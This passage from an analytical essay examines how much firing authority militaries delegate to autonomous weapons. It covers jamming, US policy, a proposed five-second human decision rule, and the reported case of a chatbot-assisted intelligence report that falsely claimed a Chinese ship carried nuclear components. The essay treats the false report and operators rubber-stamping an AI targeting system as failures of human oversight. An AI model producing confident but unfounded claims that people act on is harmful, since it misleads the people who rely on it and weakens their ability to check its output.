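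Jamming therefore led to some delegation, but it didn't require handing over the choice of target. Forces in Ukraine have also flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which a radio jammer can't affect. People who could protect the link had less reason to loosen engagement authority, as in the Mitchell Institute workshop, where teams wanted relay aircraft. This restraint may not last. A fibre limits a drone's range, and locking on requires a working video link until the operator has found a target. If jamming cuts the link before then, the force has to give up the attack or let the software search for targets.

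ARI, an American advocacy group that wants the law to require a minimum level of human involvement, thinks the operational case for autonomy is strongest when communications are lost, but that the risk of an unintended attack is also highest then.

### What US policy permits

The Pentagon's 2023 directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, was still the governing policy in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The presidential memorandum ordered an update, due in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

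Congress may put parts of it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft would require that human operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets. It would also bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The other provisions are compatible with a human on the loop, so they would permit more delegation than most of Hoover's players seem to have wanted.

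The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the administration is pushing in the same direction. In June President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In a September speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

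Hoover's players felt no pressure to adopt AI faster. They were advising a fictional President on whether to approve a system, while a real commander may hear from every superior that the force is adopting AI too slowly. This pressure probably makes commanders more willing than players to delegate. But a force can buy thousands of autonomous weapons and still require a person to approve each target, so we can't infer from faster adoption which settings commanders use.

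### A minimum of five seconds

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. The rule wouldn't apply to defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay.

ARI bases its five-second minimum on research into how quickly people come to understand a situation. With less than about three seconds, they can't form even a minimal picture, and after about seven seconds, extra time helps less and less. One of the two studies it cites was a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who watch a road rather than a radar screen. ARI also argues that when a whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator can't process a recommendation and override it in time. By that reasoning, five seconds may be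 too short, though ARI presents it as a bare minimum and also wants better training and displays.

In the earlier invented example, eight fast missiles reach a ship in about 22 seconds. If each missile had a separate five-second window, only four windows would fit. If all the windows ran at once, the ship would lose only five seconds, but the officer would have about 0.6 seconds to think about each missile. Either way, the rule would do little good, which is a reason to exempt such defences.

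It is less clear whether the exemption should cover the system in the Hoover game. That system defended ships, but requiring a person's approval reduced its effectiveness only modestly, so it could evidently tolerate some delay. If the exemption covered every defensive system, the rule would apply mainly to attacks, in which five seconds seldom matter much. The rule would then be easy to follow but would leave the hardest decisions to commanders.

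A wargame could easily test the waiver. Some teams would only have to tick a box to remove the five-second window, while others would have to write a justification for Congress. If the second group used the waiver much less often, the notification requirement would be providing some of the restraint that supporters hope for.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

A minimum decision time helps only if the person can discover that something is wrong. In a case CNN reported in September 2026, the error was almost missed, though the operation was a boarding and involved no autonomous weapon. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear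 weapons programme.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of how the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation, and found that an analyst at special operations command had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report had "almost started a war".

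The account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) rests on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The claim about a war is one source's opinion. If the account is broadly right, a machine error nearly led people to board a Chinese ship even though people controlled every step.

Adding more people to approve the operation might not have helped. Suppose three officers each have a 50 percent chance of catching an error. If they check independently, it gets past all three one time in eight. But if they all read the same confidently worded report and can't see where its claims came from, the second and third officers are likely to miss what the first missed. Officials found the error when they examined how the analyst had produced the report.

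AI wasn't necessarily the root of the problem. In Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer and a designer of the Hoover game, says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, citing CNN, reports that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards. An officer who receives a report from another office may not know what checks it has passed.

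The officials had some time to look into the ship, but an officer with five seconds to approve a shot can't ask an analyst where a claim came from. This is a weakness of the manual firing control that Hoover's players seem to have favoured. Manual control protects against the machine's mistakes only if the person has independent information or time to get it.

### What can be compared

In both wargames and practice, people often accept a machine's help with finding or reaching a target but keep the decision to attack it. Hoover's players let the machine find the target and kept the decision to fire. The Ukrainian operators found the target themselves, then let the machine finish the flight. ARI describes the Pentagon's Maven system as identifying possible targets and leaving people to decide what to do about them.

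Air defence shows the clearest difference between commanders and wargame players. Patriot units used a supervised automatic mode in 1991 and 2003, whereas Hoover's players had no such mode on their list and risked less by waiting. Their caution is therefore consistent with what Patriot crews did, and it doesn't show that a captain facing a large missile attack would insist on approving each shot.

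People may behave very differently under the same engagement authority setting. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system, early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Formally, a person approved each target, as most of Hoover's players seem to have wanted. But the players only chose the rule and never had to approve targets under it, so the game couldn't show whether their human in the loop would have checked the hundredth target as carefully as the first.

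Real commanders' reasons for their choices are also mostly hidden. Navies don't publish which firing mode each ship used, who changed it or why. Outsiders hear about cases such as the Gettysburg and the Chinese ship because something went wrong, but they rarely hear about times when an officer refused to switch to automatic. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures and near misses, which would help engineers. But the repository wouldn't show how often commanders loosen engagement authority unless it also counted the times they could have but didn't.

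A navy could collect that evidence by logging every request to change a firing mode, including refused ones, with the time and the reason. Wargame designers could then give the same situations to officers from other ships, without telling them what the real commander did, and compare the decisions.
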